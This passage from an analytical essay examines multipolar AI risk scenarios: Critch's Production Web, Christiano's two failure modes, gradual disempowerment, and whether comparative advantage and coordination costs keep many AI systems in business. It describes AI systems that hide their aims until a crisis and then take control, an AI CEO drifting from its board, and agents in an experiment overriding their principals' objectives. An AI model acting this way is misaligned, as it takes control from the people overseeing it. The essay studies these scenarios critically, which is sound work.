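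All the versions end the same way. Critch attributes this to a robust agent-agnostic process they share, meaning one that keeps its course whichever agents carry out its steps. His example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one of them stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because anyone can lead the way. In the Production Web, the process is competitive pressure to produce more. Faster production methods displace slower ones, whichever jobs firms automate first and whether banks adapt or lose their customers.

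If Critch is right, making one AI system safe or shutting one company down will not be enough. Changing what a whole group does can be easier than changing what one member does, just as it can be easier to persuade a group of friends to skip a restaurant than to persuade one of them to stay behind. He therefore wants people to reduce competitive pressure and cooperate better, as well as to give AI systems strong preferences against human extinction. Processes that don't depend on any one participant can also be useful. For example, Critch endorses a proposal for a market in which regulators compete to find ways of managing AI risks.

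The different versions illustrate the concept well, but they are weak evidence that real competition is so hard to stop, because Critch chose each ending and could just as easily have let the regulators succeed.

Critch's "flash war" has the same structure. Two countries each build AI to monitor the other's weapons, and each threatens to annihilate the other if its system detects an attack. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In one version the system retaliates automatically, and in the other, officials under public orders to retaliate believe its false report. Critch thinks the underlying danger is that each side relies on threats to deter the other, though a more reliable detector would make such a war less likely.

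In the comments, Carl Shulman doubted that leaders would completely and irreversibly hand over such weapons to systems so bad at foreseeing disaster. Another commenter replied that leaders might misjudge this ability if the systems were better than people at many other things.

### The ascended economy

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander described a similar economy five years before Critch. In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), he imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in progress, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht, and at the end of the supply chain a mother wants to drive her child to soccer practice. The company replaces the inventor, the workers and the chief executive with machines, and its profits rise each time. Then an automated investment fund buys the company, and its batteries go into trucks that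 carry raw materials to other automated companies. If every company changed in this way, the economy could grow enormously without benefiting anyone.

Alexander also describes how two companies could go on trading and expanding forever, even if nobody else wanted their products. One makes mining robots and accepts steel as payment, and the other makes steel and accepts mining robots.

But Alexander doubted that such loops would form except by accident. The first companies had to sell to people, the next could sell to those companies, and people provided the original investment, so nobody would have an obvious reason to pay for a closed loop. He was more worried about small errors in long chains of companies. If 100 companies stood between a consumer and a mine, and each passed on 99% of what the one before it wanted, only about 37% of the consumer's wishes would reach the mine.

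Alexander did not expect any of this to happen, because he thought superintelligence would probably emerge suddenly in a laboratory, before people could build an economy around it. His story keeps most of the assumptions of Hanson's *The Age of Em*, including fast growth and no early intelligence explosion, but replaces the ems with software that is less human.

### Christiano's two failures and Hanson's reply

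Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways that people might lose control. The first arises because trial and error works best for goals that people can measure quickly. An AI system can learn to persuade a voter by trying many messages and counting the results, but it cannot learn in the same way to help the voter decide what is true. Machine learning therefore makes institutions much better at achieving what they measure. Police forces reduce complaints and reported crime, partly by hiding their failures. Companies raise profits, increasingly by manipulating customers and regulators. Investors try to use their wealth to change the world, but their advisers only persuade them that they are succeeding.

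People notice some of these problems and correct them, until the system becomes too complicated for anyone to understand. Because people do get richer for a while, there may be no clear moment when things go wrong. Some countries might slow down, but Christiano expects them to fall behind economically and militarily.

In his second scenario, training produces some AI systems that seek influence for its own sake. They behave well at first because good behavior earns them more responsibility. Then a war, natural disaster or major cyberattack makes some automated systems fail, causing others to fail. The influence-seeking systems now gain more by taking control than by cooperating. They don't need a common plan because they all face the same opportunity at the same time.

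Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* that economists have studied similar problems for decades. When someone hires an agent, such as a lawyer or a manager, the agent can earn extra income, called agency rent, because the employer cannot see everything the agent knows and does. Hanson thinks the employer's losses to agency rent grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. Christiano's fear requires the losses to grow so fast that people end up far worse off than before, and Hanson knew of no research that supports this.

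Hanson also pointed out that economists usually model agents as reasoning perfectly, and still find only modest losses. He gave the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs help managing a fortune or kingdom. The child would not obviously be better off with less intelligent advisers.

The example is a good answer to the view that intelligence alone makes an agent dangerous. But Hanson also lists conditions that make agents harder to manage, including hidden actions and easy coordination among agents. Christiano's influence-seeking systems meet the first condition and, in a crisis, come close to meeting the second. Christiano has also said that his scenario does not need extremely high agency rents. If AI systems kept only 5% of the output of an economy a thousand times larger than today's, they would have 50 times as much as the whole world produces now. People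 would still have the other 95%, so how bad this outcome would be for them depends largely on whether they would really control it.

One reader objected that Hanson considers the typical agent, whereas a single dangerous one could be enough. If 1,000 systems each had an independent 0.1% chance of turning dangerous, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63%. If one did, the others might contain it. That protection fails if the systems turn dangerous together, as they do in Christiano's second scenario.

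Another reader of Hanson's reply cited a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson, who gave AI agents a simple online shopping task that created a conflict of interest with the people they worked for. Agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overrode those people's objectives. GPT-3.5 adjusted its behavior more when Phelps and Ranson changed who had which information, while GPT-4 kept more rigidly to its earlier training. Both models are several generations old, and the experiment did not test whether competition between firms makes such conflicts worse.

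### Gradual disempowerment

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a conference version of *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that people could lose their influence even if AI systems never plan to take it. Economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people to function. As AI takes over people's work and decisions, that reason disappears.

In the economy, people lose their wages and then their say in how companies operate. In culture, AI produces most of what people read and watch. Groups whose ideas made them unproductive used to be at a disadvantage, but that check on ideas disappears when machines do the work. In politics, a state that no longer needs its citizens' labor has less reason to look after them, and AI increasingly drafts, interprets and carries out its laws. Losses in one area can cause losses in the others. For example, if enough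 people come to admire handing decisions to AI, they will support companies and politicians who do so.

*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a supportive review, calls gradual disempowerment a major part of the problem with advanced AI and offers no good solution. The researcher Tom Davidson is less convinced, and argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people who lose their wages can still live on income from capital, which AI can invest for them. He adds that if AI systems earned wages, competition might push those wages down to the cost of running the systems, and governments could tax the rest.

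Davidson therefore thinks the most convincing versions of the story either depend on badly aligned AI or end with power in the hands of a few people. He thinks everyone could lose power despite well-aligned AI, but guesses this is ten times less likely than either of the other two outcomes.

### What the stories assume

Five assumptions do most of the work in these stories:

1. No government or group of governments can stop the process or tax enough of its gains.
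2. Companies and countries that hold back lose out to those that do not.
3. People still own the automated firms but no longer direct them.
4. Automated firms can prosper without human customers.
5. AI speeds up competition more than it helps people reach agreements.

The flash war depends mainly on the fifth. The Production Web needs all of them, and its critics have concentrated on the third.

### Who directs an automated firm?

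In the comments on Critch's post, Christiano asked how shareholders come to lose so much. A firm whose AI faithfully served its shareholders would also automate everything, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as possible. He argued that competition explains why firms produce and invest a lot, but not what they do with the proceeds. If food and oxygen ran short, an AI that served its shareholders would work as hard to secure them as to secure electricity for its factories. He also asked why an AI chief executive that could see the danger would not tell its board.

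Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree, and that small imperfections add up. A system that is 99.99% reliable at each step will almost certainly make a mistake within a million steps. He imagined an AI chief executive that at first meets its board regularly to check that it is doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to hold fewer. The AI may warn that its decisions will match the board's wishes less well, but it obeys. Every company's board would prefer that all the companies slow down, but the boards fail to agree on it, partly because of antitrust law.

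Christiano was not persuaded. He considered an AI that keeps its board happy from day to day while drifting from what the board really wants to be a standard example of misalignment. Critch was willing to call it misaligned, but still thought research on bargaining between companies would do more good than additional alignment research.

Christiano attributes the ending of the Production Web to misalignment, and his explanation is better than Critch's, because a firm that lets its shareholders suffocate is not serving them, however competitive its industry is. Critch does better at explaining why boards would put misaligned systems in charge, and even Shulman, who sided with Christiano, agreed that competitive pressure is the main reason people would give poorly aligned AI enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. Competition therefore makes misalignment more dangerous in this story, but misalignment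 is still the cause.

Critch and Christiano also disagreed about whether automated firms would act together. Critch thought the parts of rival societies that care most about production would cooperate so well that they could overwhelm everyone else. Christiano asked why an American manufacturer would share its methods with a Chinese competitor, since firms that gave away their methods would do worse than firms that sold them. Critch answered that two monopolies might charge each other less if both gained from it. His example shows that some deals are possible, but not that firms would form a bloc against their owners.

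Kulveit, replying to Davidson, questioned whether ownership brings control. Property rights depend on a state to enforce them, and officials can collect money in someone's name without giving that person any say over the spending. Britain's tax agency is still called "His Majesty's Revenue and Customs," although the king no longer decides how the revenue is spent. Kulveit expects a government's AI systems to serve the government as an institution, with its leaders approving whatever the systems recommend. Davidson asked why those leaders would not foresee this and change the systems' goals.

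David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's coauthors, made a similar comparison in a podcast interview. English aristocrats had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth that industrialization created. Kings also went from having absolute power to being figureheads.

A commenter on Davidson's post objected that kings did not lose their power so quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later British kings gave up power after seeing what had happened to Louis XVI. Aristocrats are a better example of peaceful decline. But the people who got rich in their place owned the new factories themselves, whereas AI systems start out as someone's property. The comparison works best as a warning to people who own land and ordinary businesses but have no stake in AI.

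### The cost of holding back

Christiano also put numbers on the second assumption. Suppose owners reinvest 99% of their income on average, while one owner reinvests 95% and spends more on human welfare. Christiano estimated that this owner's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. A simple model, in which wealth grows in proportion to the fraction reinvested, gives an even smaller loss:

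final share = initial share × G^(s/S − 1)

Here G is how many times larger the economy becomes, s is the fraction that this owner reinvests, and S is the average. With Christiano's figures, the owner keeps about 69% of the original share. An owner who reinvested only half would keep about 1%. An owner can therefore spend a few percent on people and still keep most of the original share, but would lose nearly all of it by giving up half of all investment.

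Critch agreed that supporting people would cost very little in the long run. He was more worried about the early years, when firms gain an advantage by acting quickly. He imagined two rival societies that both want to preserve human values. In one, a group that cares only about efficiency becomes influential and makes that society more productive. The rival feels threatened and lets a similar group grow. No single step is large enough to make leaders on both sides stop and negotiate. Christiano asked why people who care only about power should do better than people who care about human welfare but also invest for the future. Critch answered that the second group might find it easiest to invest in the first group's firms or copy them, but this assumes that those firms are already ahead.

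The delay caused by human oversight is a stronger reason to think that restraint is a competitive disadvantage. As with Drexler's services, waiting for people's approval holds a firm back more as AI gets faster, whatever the owner does with the profits. Trustworthy AI could reduce that delay by doing much of the checking. One defender of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that verifying that an AI system can be trusted would remain very expensive, even if the system were perfectly aligned, and that companies willing to skip this step would win. So the second assumption is plausible while people find it hard to tell which systems they can trust, but much less plausible once that becomes easy.

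### Companies without customers

The Production Web can run without human customers, but this alone would not make it dangerous. In an economy that reinvests 99% of its income, consumers buy only 1% of what it produces, even if people own every company and decide what each one does. Heavy trade among automated firms is therefore poor evidence that people have lost control.

A reader of Alexander's essay thought people would be hard to remove from the economy entirely. Even if AI made almost everyone's work obsolete, the few million extremely rich people who owned the first AI systems would still want things. Alexander saw that an economy could grow much larger than its owners needed. He joked that it might end up delivering water from Pluto's glaciers to rich people who could think of nothing better to buy. Such an economy would be wasteful, but people would still be in charge.

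Governments are a more likely source of unlimited demand. A government that fears its neighbor may keep buying weapons, and the factories that make them, for as long as the neighbor does the same. This would give firms a reason to produce far more than consumers want, without the accidents that Alexander's closed loops require. But because the customers would be governments, people could still end it by agreement.

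### Stopping the process, or agreeing to

Shulman argued in the comments on Critch's post that a few governments could stop the Production Web. By his figures from 2021, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China produced more than 40% of the world's output, and AI and computing were even more concentrated. These governments regulate companies and invade small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they have avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. If their AI advisers were honest, they would warn leaders that unregulated competition was about to kill them. The leaders would be few enough to negotiate, and their countries could show some restraint and still stay ahead of everyone else.

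Shulman acknowledged that this could change if AI let small firms and countries match the great powers before the great powers could prevent it. The first assumption is therefore more plausible in a very multipolar world than in a mildly multipolar one. Davidson also chose a very multipolar world when he tried to construct the best case for gradual disempowerment. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries, and hundreds of firms adapting AI for particular markets, with too many people involved for anyone to organize a halt. The present race, in which two American companies set the pace, looks more like the world Shulman described.

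Taxes are easier to impose than a complete halt. In Critch's version with lax regulation, firms move to the countries with the loosest rules, and they might also move to those with the lowest taxes. Christiano thought that low-tax countries would gain an advantage very slowly, and that the wealth people usually lose in wars would matter much more.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that stories of gradual decline leave out resistance. In the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues, every feedback loop makes matters worse, and nobody organizes effectively against the change. Jedlička expects people to react to what they believe AI will do, perhaps long before it does it, just as customers can ruin a healthy bank by rushing to withdraw their money. His criticism applies less to Critch, who describes citizens demanding a shutdown, or to Christiano, who expects populist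 movements for reform. But in their stories the resistance arrives too late or has little direction, while Jedlička argues that it could start early.

Early reactions would not necessarily help. Jedlička describes how the success of the Manhattan Project convinced governments of the military value of science, and they then spent heavily on research with military uses. Fear of AI might lead to a treaty or to an arms race.

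AI could also make it easier to reach agreements. One commenter on Critch's post suggested that people could leave the design of cooperative AI to systems that already served their owners well. Davidson noted that only a few people lead the main countries and AI companies, and that people who deal with each other repeatedly have good reasons to keep their promises.

But he also described a circular problem in which one country's AI can confirm that another country's AI will keep its word only by inspecting that AI's code and training data. The second country will refuse the inspection because the inspector might take its secrets home. Shulman's proposal for AI inspectors that are restored to an earlier saved state after each visit could help, but only if both sides already trusted the inspectors. One of Kulveit's coauthors added that the parties to a deal may not agree on how to divide its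 benefits, and that some leaders might knowingly accept a century of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterward.

Critch's fastest story depends heavily on the fifth assumption. By day 150, automated organizations that run on a new digital currency have deals with almost every major company. By the start of the second year, one of them has persuaded the leaders of every nuclear-armed country to give up their weapons, in some cases by sending lethal drones to pressure them. If AI is this good at arranging deals, people could use it to negotiate the agreements that Critch says they need. They cannot do so in the story because the organizations are not working for them, which is an alignment failure.

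### Where the many actors come from

These stories mostly describe what would happen in a world with many AI systems, and they give few reasons to expect such a world. Alexander borrows his from Hanson. Christiano says he assumes that society uses AI widely, and that this becomes less likely the faster AI improves. He thinks that with a fast enough takeoff, the same basic problems would arise inside a single laboratory. Kulveit and colleagues start from firms and states that are already competing. Part of their argument does not depend on competition, since a single world government with a fully automated economy would not need its citizens' labor either. But it would be freer to look after them, because no competitor could exploit its generosity.

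Critch comes closest to arguing that there will be many actors. He finds it particularly plausible that several would trade or fight with one another, however fast events moved. He also thinks competition makes it more likely that someone will build factories that build more factories, because competition favors whoever produces fastest. But this second point is about what many actors would do once they exist, and he grants that a singleton could also cover the Earth with such factories.

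In his fastest story, three of the automated organizations do that. Each factory takes about six hours to build and produces five more every day until it runs out of materials. At that rate, one factory would become more than a million in eight days, and a day's head start would give an organization six times as many factories as a rival. One of the three begins to expand faster. Critch has them divide the planet into three sectors to avoid a conflict. He does not explain why the leader would accept a third of the Earth when waiting a few more days could leave it far larger than both rivals combined.

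## Whether specialization and trade keep many AI systems in business

Most stories about competition among many AI systems assume that many systems will exist. The theory of comparative advantage might explain why they would, even if one system is best at everything. Each weaker system could trade with the strongest one, specializing in whatever it does least badly by comparison. If that works for AI, something like Hanson's many tools or Drexler's diverse services could survive alongside a superior general system.

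### Gains from trade

Suppose system A can make 100 designs or 50 proofs in an hour, and system B can make 10 designs or 8 proofs. A is better at both, but it gives up two designs for each proof it makes, while B gives up only 1.25. B therefore has a comparative advantage in proofs, meaning that it gives up less of other goods to make each one.

If B trades proofs to A for 1.5 designs each, both gain. In an hour B makes 8 proofs and gets 12 designs for them, two more than it could have made itself. A gives 12 designs for proofs that would have taken it as long to make as 16 designs. Any rate between 1.25 and 2 designs per proof would benefit both, and the rate only determines how they split the total gain of six designs an hour.

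Economists first used this reasoning to explain trade between countries. It suits countries well because land and most workers stay where they are, and a productive country cannot replace another country's workers with copies of its own workers.

### The copying test

Software is easy to copy. Suppose A and B each run on one chip of the same kind. The owner of B's chip can earn 12 designs an hour by running B and selling proofs, or make 100 designs an hour by running a copy of A. If A's developer offers a license for less than 88 designs an hour, the owner will switch. B then has no work, even though it still has the same comparative advantage in proofs.

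The chip's owner stays in business and earns more. Comparative advantage protects people who hold scarce inputs, such as chips, electricity and land, but not the weaker software that runs on them.

System B stays in use if the developer of the stronger system, A, refuses to license A. A market full of weaker systems could therefore mean that the leading developer is keeping its best system for itself, which would do little to reassure people worried about a dominant project.

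The result also changes if A needs more hardware than B. Suppose B still runs on one chip:

| Chips that A needs | A's hourly output per chip | B's hourly output per chip | Best use of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 designs or 50 proofs | 10 designs or 8 proofs | A for everything |
| 8 | 12.5 designs or 6.25 proofs | 10 designs or 8 proofs | A for designs, B for proofs |
| 20 | 5 designs or 2.5 proofs | 10 designs or 8 proofs | B for everything |

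B remains useful for proofs if A needs more than 6.25 chips, and for designs as well if A needs more than 10. This assumes B's work is as good as A's. B's low running costs don't help with a hard theorem that only A can prove.

### When trade stops paying

Trade also takes effort. The six designs gained each hour would take A 3.6 minutes to make. If A spends more time than that finding B, explaining the job and checking the proofs, it should make its own proofs. If A becomes ten times as fast and B does not improve, the same six designs would take A only 22 seconds. Giving the work to another copy of A also takes effort, but if B falls far enough behind, trading with it may no longer be worthwhile.

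The theory also assumes that each side keeps what it owns. At the prices above, A's owner gains four designs an hour by trading with B, but would gain 100 by seizing B's chip and running a copy of A on it. A's owner could get much of that gain peacefully by buying or renting the chip. Which of these happens depends on the law and on how well B's owner can defend the chip.

### People, horses and sunlight

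In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economist Noah Smith (2024) used comparative advantage to argue that people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better at everything. In his example, a unit of computing power produces $1,000 of value in a one-hour doctor's appointment, and a human doctor produces $200. The same computing power would produce $2,000 in electrical engineering, so using it for the appointment wastes $1,000, and it makes more sense for the human to see the patient. He thinks more plentiful chips would not change this, because a richer society would find more valuable uses for AI.

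His numbers also show how scarce computing power has to stay for the human doctor to keep the work. If using it for the appointment displaces other work worth *c* dollars, and the doctor charges *w*, the patient gains 1,000 − *c* from the AI and 200 − *w* from the doctor. The patient will choose the doctor only if *c* is more than 800 + *w*. If *c* is $2,000, she can charge up to $200. If *c* is $900, she has to charge less than $100, and if it is below $800, she could not get the work even for free. She would then need to find a job in which AI's lead is smaller. *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level.

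When Smith reran the essay on his blog Noahpinion in 2026, he stressed that he had called this future possible, not certain. It requires AI to be limited by something people do not need, such as computing power, rather than by something both need, such as energy. Horses lost their jobs pulling things partly because people had better uses for the city land that stables occupied. AI's owners might likewise bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford food.

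Weaker AI systems don't meet Smith's condition, because anyone with a license to a better model can run it on the weaker model's chips, whereas nobody can run it on a doctor's brain. His argument therefore gives some reason to think people will keep their jobs, but almost no reason to think weaker AI systems will stay in use.

Later in 2024, Yudkowsky attacked a related argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, without mentioning Smith. Some people who want to speed up AI say that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. Yudkowsky replied that Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, and that the same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77. Arnault does not hand out $77 just because he can afford to. Someone could sell him a cookie for that price, but only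 if he couldn't get one more cheaply elsewhere.

Yudkowsky accepts that a more productive country gains by trading with a less productive one, and works through an example with hot dogs and buns. But he says the calculation assumes that everyone's labor will continue to exist. He points out that horses were sent to glue factories because their work was not always worth the hay they ate, and that Europeans took land from Native Americans because trading with them was not necessarily more profitable than taking it. As with the chip in the copying test, Earth could buy its sunlight only by using it to make goods that superintelligences valued more than anything they could make with the same light.

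Smith and Yudkowsky agree on more of the economics than their conclusions suggest. Smith accepts the point about horses, but he thinks chips are scarce for reasons other than energy, since the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years while energy prices have changed little. He also expects governments to tax AI's owners or limit their energy use before people starve, and in 2026 he called for some legal limit on data centers. Yudkowsky imagines superintelligences that no government can restrain. On that assumption, he is right that trade would not save anyone, and having several superintelligences would not help if none of them cared about people. If governments can still enforce property rights, Smith's outcome is possible, but governments would be responsible for much of what he credits to comparative advantage.

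### Small models, private data and security

The best argument for using weaker AI systems is that they cost less to run. *Exstill* (2026) cites researchers who estimated that a model with 7 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion. They also thought small models could handle 40–70% of the calls to large models in three systems for building AI agents, because many steps are narrow and repetitive.

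Christou and Tsoumakas (2026), in *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*, tested small models on identifying how the people, places and organizations in a text are related. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on examples of the task. On general texts it scored 0.83, against 0.69 for GPT-5.4 and 0.66 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a measure that combines how many relations a model finds with how many of its answers are right. The comparison was uneven, because the two large models got brief instructions and no examples. An older kind of model also beat both large models after similar training. Christou and Tsoumakas attribute the difference to training on the task and do not claim that small models are inherently better.

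*An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) takes the case for small models too far. It proposes choosing the model with the highest ratio of performance to energy use and cost. By that rule, a model that is right 60% of the time beats one that is right 95% of the time but costs ten times as much. That may be fine for sorting email, but a hospital would pay for the better answers. The paper also calls for expert-level performance, which the formula needs as a separate condition.

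Private data gives an organization another reason to have its own model. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) compared two ways of training on specialized data, in fields ranging from music notation to mathematical proofs. Developers usually train a general model first and add the specialized data at the end. Mixing it in from the start, as 1–5% of the total, consistently worked better, especially in fields least like ordinary web text. A company with unusual records may therefore want a model built around them. But the records are the scarce input, and the company could also let a leading laboratory train a version of the laboratory's model on them for a fee.

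Local knowledge can be hard to collect in one place, but a general model can often read a firm's documents as it works. Legal and technical restrictions may be a bigger obstacle to using a general model. *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap* (2026) adapted models to German medicine for users with limited computing power and strict rules. Extra training, followed by merging models, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against a 24-billion-parameter general model about 3.5-fold. It also made the adapted models wordier and prone to mixing languages.

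A hospital that cannot send patient records to outside companies needs a model that runs on its own computers, but this could be a general-purpose open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters. Security is a better reason for variety when one model checks another, because copies of the same model share blind spots. A bank that uses one company's model to process payments might therefore want another company's model to review them.

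### The dispute over medical AI

Medicine is a good test of whether specialized AI tools beat general models, because companies already sell both to doctors. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that general models did better. *Nature Medicine* published a version of the study in 2026. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini answered 97.4% of medical licensing questions correctly, compared with 89.6% for the clinical tool OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. The gap was wider on realistic conversations, where GPT scored 88.0% and the two clinical tools just over 60%. One reviewer thought the first version had fundamental flaws that undermined its conclusions, according to the journal's *Peer Review File*.

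Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, got the opposite result. They had 149 physicians compare pairs of answers to 620 real questions from doctors, without knowing which system wrote which answer. OpenEvidence came first on all five measures. On accuracy, its win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate, while Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost, and GPT-5.5 lost far more often than it won.

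However, the questions came from OpenEvidence's own users, and the company sent out the surveys. Its lead was smaller among physicians without an OpenEvidence account, and its lead in accuracy fell to 14 points on questions from a public benchmark. Because OpenEvidence still led in both cases, bias from its users and surveys is unlikely to explain the whole result. Feng and colleagues attribute the lead to engineering and customization, and say that general models could serve the same purpose. Their study is therefore better evidence for specialized products than for specialized models.

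Size and general ability still matter a lot among models. *LiveMedBench* (2026) tested 38 models on medical cases, and general models consistently beat medical ones. GPT-5.2 scored 39.2%, far above the best medical model. Medical training did help small models, though. One medical model with 27 billion parameters scored 5.9%, close to the 6.4% of Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash. Developers have since released stronger general models, so these results may understate what general models can do.

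### How many models and suppliers firms use

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied usage records from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models, and from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. No model led in every kind of work. Programmers mostly used models near the frontier, while people who needed translation or role-play chose much less capable ones. Models from Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share of OpenRouter's traffic at some point in 2025.

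On Azure, the share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to nearly 50% in mid-2025. Most of these firms still sent over 90% of their work to a single model, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation with the others. Many of the firms using several models probably had only one supplier, because OpenAI made the only widely used models on Azure at the time.

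Payment records are better evidence about suppliers. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 44.8% of the American businesses that use the payments company Ramp paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI, and 56.8% paid at least one AI company. The first two figures add up to 85.4%, which is 28.6 points more than the third, so at least 28.6% of the businesses must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI. Kharazian's earlier report, *Anthropic's breakout month*, put this overlap at 16%, up from 8% a year before. He suggested that different teams might have lasting preferences for different models, or that firms might be trying out a second supplier before settling on one. The overlap has kept growing since, which would be surprising if most firms were about to choose. But payment records do not show how a firm divides its work between suppliers.

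Cheaper models have not yet taken much business from the leaders. Open-weight models cost around 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, but they handled only about a quarter of OpenRouter's traffic in December 2025, according to Demirer and colleagues. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process), found that models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5–0.7% more. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that 5.8% of businesses that paid for AI in June 2026 used platforms offering open and Chinese models. Of these, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic.

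Firms can often save money without changing suppliers. According to Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, some now make a cheaper model the default for their staff, and the growth has gone to standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet. In June 2026, Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens for Claude Opus 4.8 and $5 for its smaller Haiku 4.5, according to a price list in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026).

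### Many tasks, many models, many owners

AI systems will almost certainly do many different tasks, but a single general model could do most of them. Many models will probably also stay in use, because running a large model on an easy task wastes computing power. Having many tasks and many models doesn't require many owners, since one company can sell all the models.

Translation was the most concentrated of the categories that Demirer and colleagues measured on OpenRouter, even though its buyers choose cheap models of modest ability, which should leave room for many suppliers. Translation scored close to 8,000 on an index that adds up the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A market split 89% to 11% between two suppliers would score about the same. Programming, health and marketing scored between 3,000 and 5,000, similar to markets with two or three equal suppliers.

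Comparative advantage helps keep many owners of chips, power stations and data in business, as long as the law protects their property, but they could all be running the same company's model. The best reason to expect several owners of leading models is that buyers do not want to depend on one supplier. Suppose a firm gives a tenth of its work to a second supplier whose model is 10% less useful. The firm loses only 1% of its output in exchange for protection against outages and price increases, and the second supplier gets money to keep improving. If the second-best model were 90% less useful, the same policy would reduce the firm's output by 9%, and far fewer firms would accept that.

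## Whether coordination costs limit a dominant AI project

Buyers who want a second supplier help keep rival AI companies in business. Rivals would also survive if the leading company could not grow large enough to do without them. Hanson partly relies on this limit on growth when he says that a runaway project would have to manage enormous internal coordination problems. Coordination costs, the costs of informing, directing, checking and aligning the parts of an organization, can grow faster than the organization itself. They help explain why no single firm runs a whole economy, but AI might greatly reduce them.

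### Why firms stop growing

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist when markets can also coordinate production. In the Lancashire cotton industry, a weaver could rent power and workshop space and get looms and yarn on credit, without working for anyone. But buyers in a market have to find suppliers, compare prices and negotiate contracts. A firm avoids some of this by having managers give orders, though managers make more mistakes as they take on more. A firm therefore grows until handling one more task internally would cost as much as buying it from someone else.

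AI could lower both the cost of organizing work inside a firm and the cost of buying it from outside. Suppose a task costs 10 to organize inside a firm and 12 to buy, so the firm does it itself. If AI cuts those costs to 5 and 3, the firm will buy it instead. Better AI could therefore make firms smaller if it helps them write and enforce contracts more than it helps them manage their own staff.

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, attributed the limit on firm size to layers of management. In an example where each manager directs ten people and each layer carries out 90% of what the layer above intended, a firm with 10,000 workers at the bottom passes instructions through four steps, and about 66% of the intention survives. With a million workers there are six steps, and about 53% survives. Van Witteloostuijn (2015) credits Williamson with showing that this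 loss of control is a plausible explanation for limits on firm size. In the example, though, the larger firm still gets far more done in total. The loss stops it from growing only if smaller rivals can do the same work more cheaply.

The loss also depends on how managers check the work. The economists Calvo and Wellisz showed in 1978 that if workers cannot tell when someone is monitoring them, extra layers of management do not limit a firm's size. A company can come close to this case by recording everything its AI agents do and reviewing parts of it later, as long as the agents cannot guess which parts.

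Friedrich Hayek, another economist, focused more on what the people at the top can know. In 1945 he argued that much useful knowledge is local and temporary, such as a shipper's knowledge that a particular vessel will sail half empty. Prices let people act on such knowledge without collecting it in one place. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and manufacturers use less of it, even if they never learn why. Hayek was criticizing central planning by governments, but a company that tried to replace most of the economy would have the same difficulty gathering local knowledge.

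### A simple cost model

A firm that makes *n* units has some costs that do not depend on *n*, such as designing the product, and some that grow with its size. Suppose its average cost per unit is:

F/n + c·n

Here F is the fixed cost and c measures how quickly coordination gets more expensive. The first term falls as the firm grows and the second rises. Their sum is lowest when they are equal, which happens at n = √(F/c). If F is 10,000 and c is 1, the cheapest size is 100 and each unit costs 200. If AI cuts c a hundredfold, the cheapest size rises to 1,000 and each unit costs 20.

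Under this formula, many firms can remain efficient even after large improvements in coordination. If buyers want 100,000 units, the hundredfold cut reduces the number of efficient firms from 1,000 to 100. c would have to fall a millionfold from its original level before one firm could supply all buyers most cheaply.

The result depends heavily on how fast the second term grows. In a hierarchy, the number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the number of workers. If coordination costs grew the same way, the term would be c·ln(n) and the cheapest size would be F/c, which is 10,000 before the hundredfold cut and a million after it, so one firm could easily supply the whole market.

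The model also leaves out differences in quality, the power of large firms to influence prices and laws, and their ability to split into divisions that rarely need to consult each other. It probably exaggerates the penalty for being the wrong size. In the model, a firm twice the most efficient size has costs 25% above the minimum, but *Efficient Size and Firm Concentration* quotes a review of evidence that firms of very different sizes in an industry are often about equally efficient. If so, a leading AI company could grow well past its most efficient size without losing many customers.

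### When coordination stops being a limit

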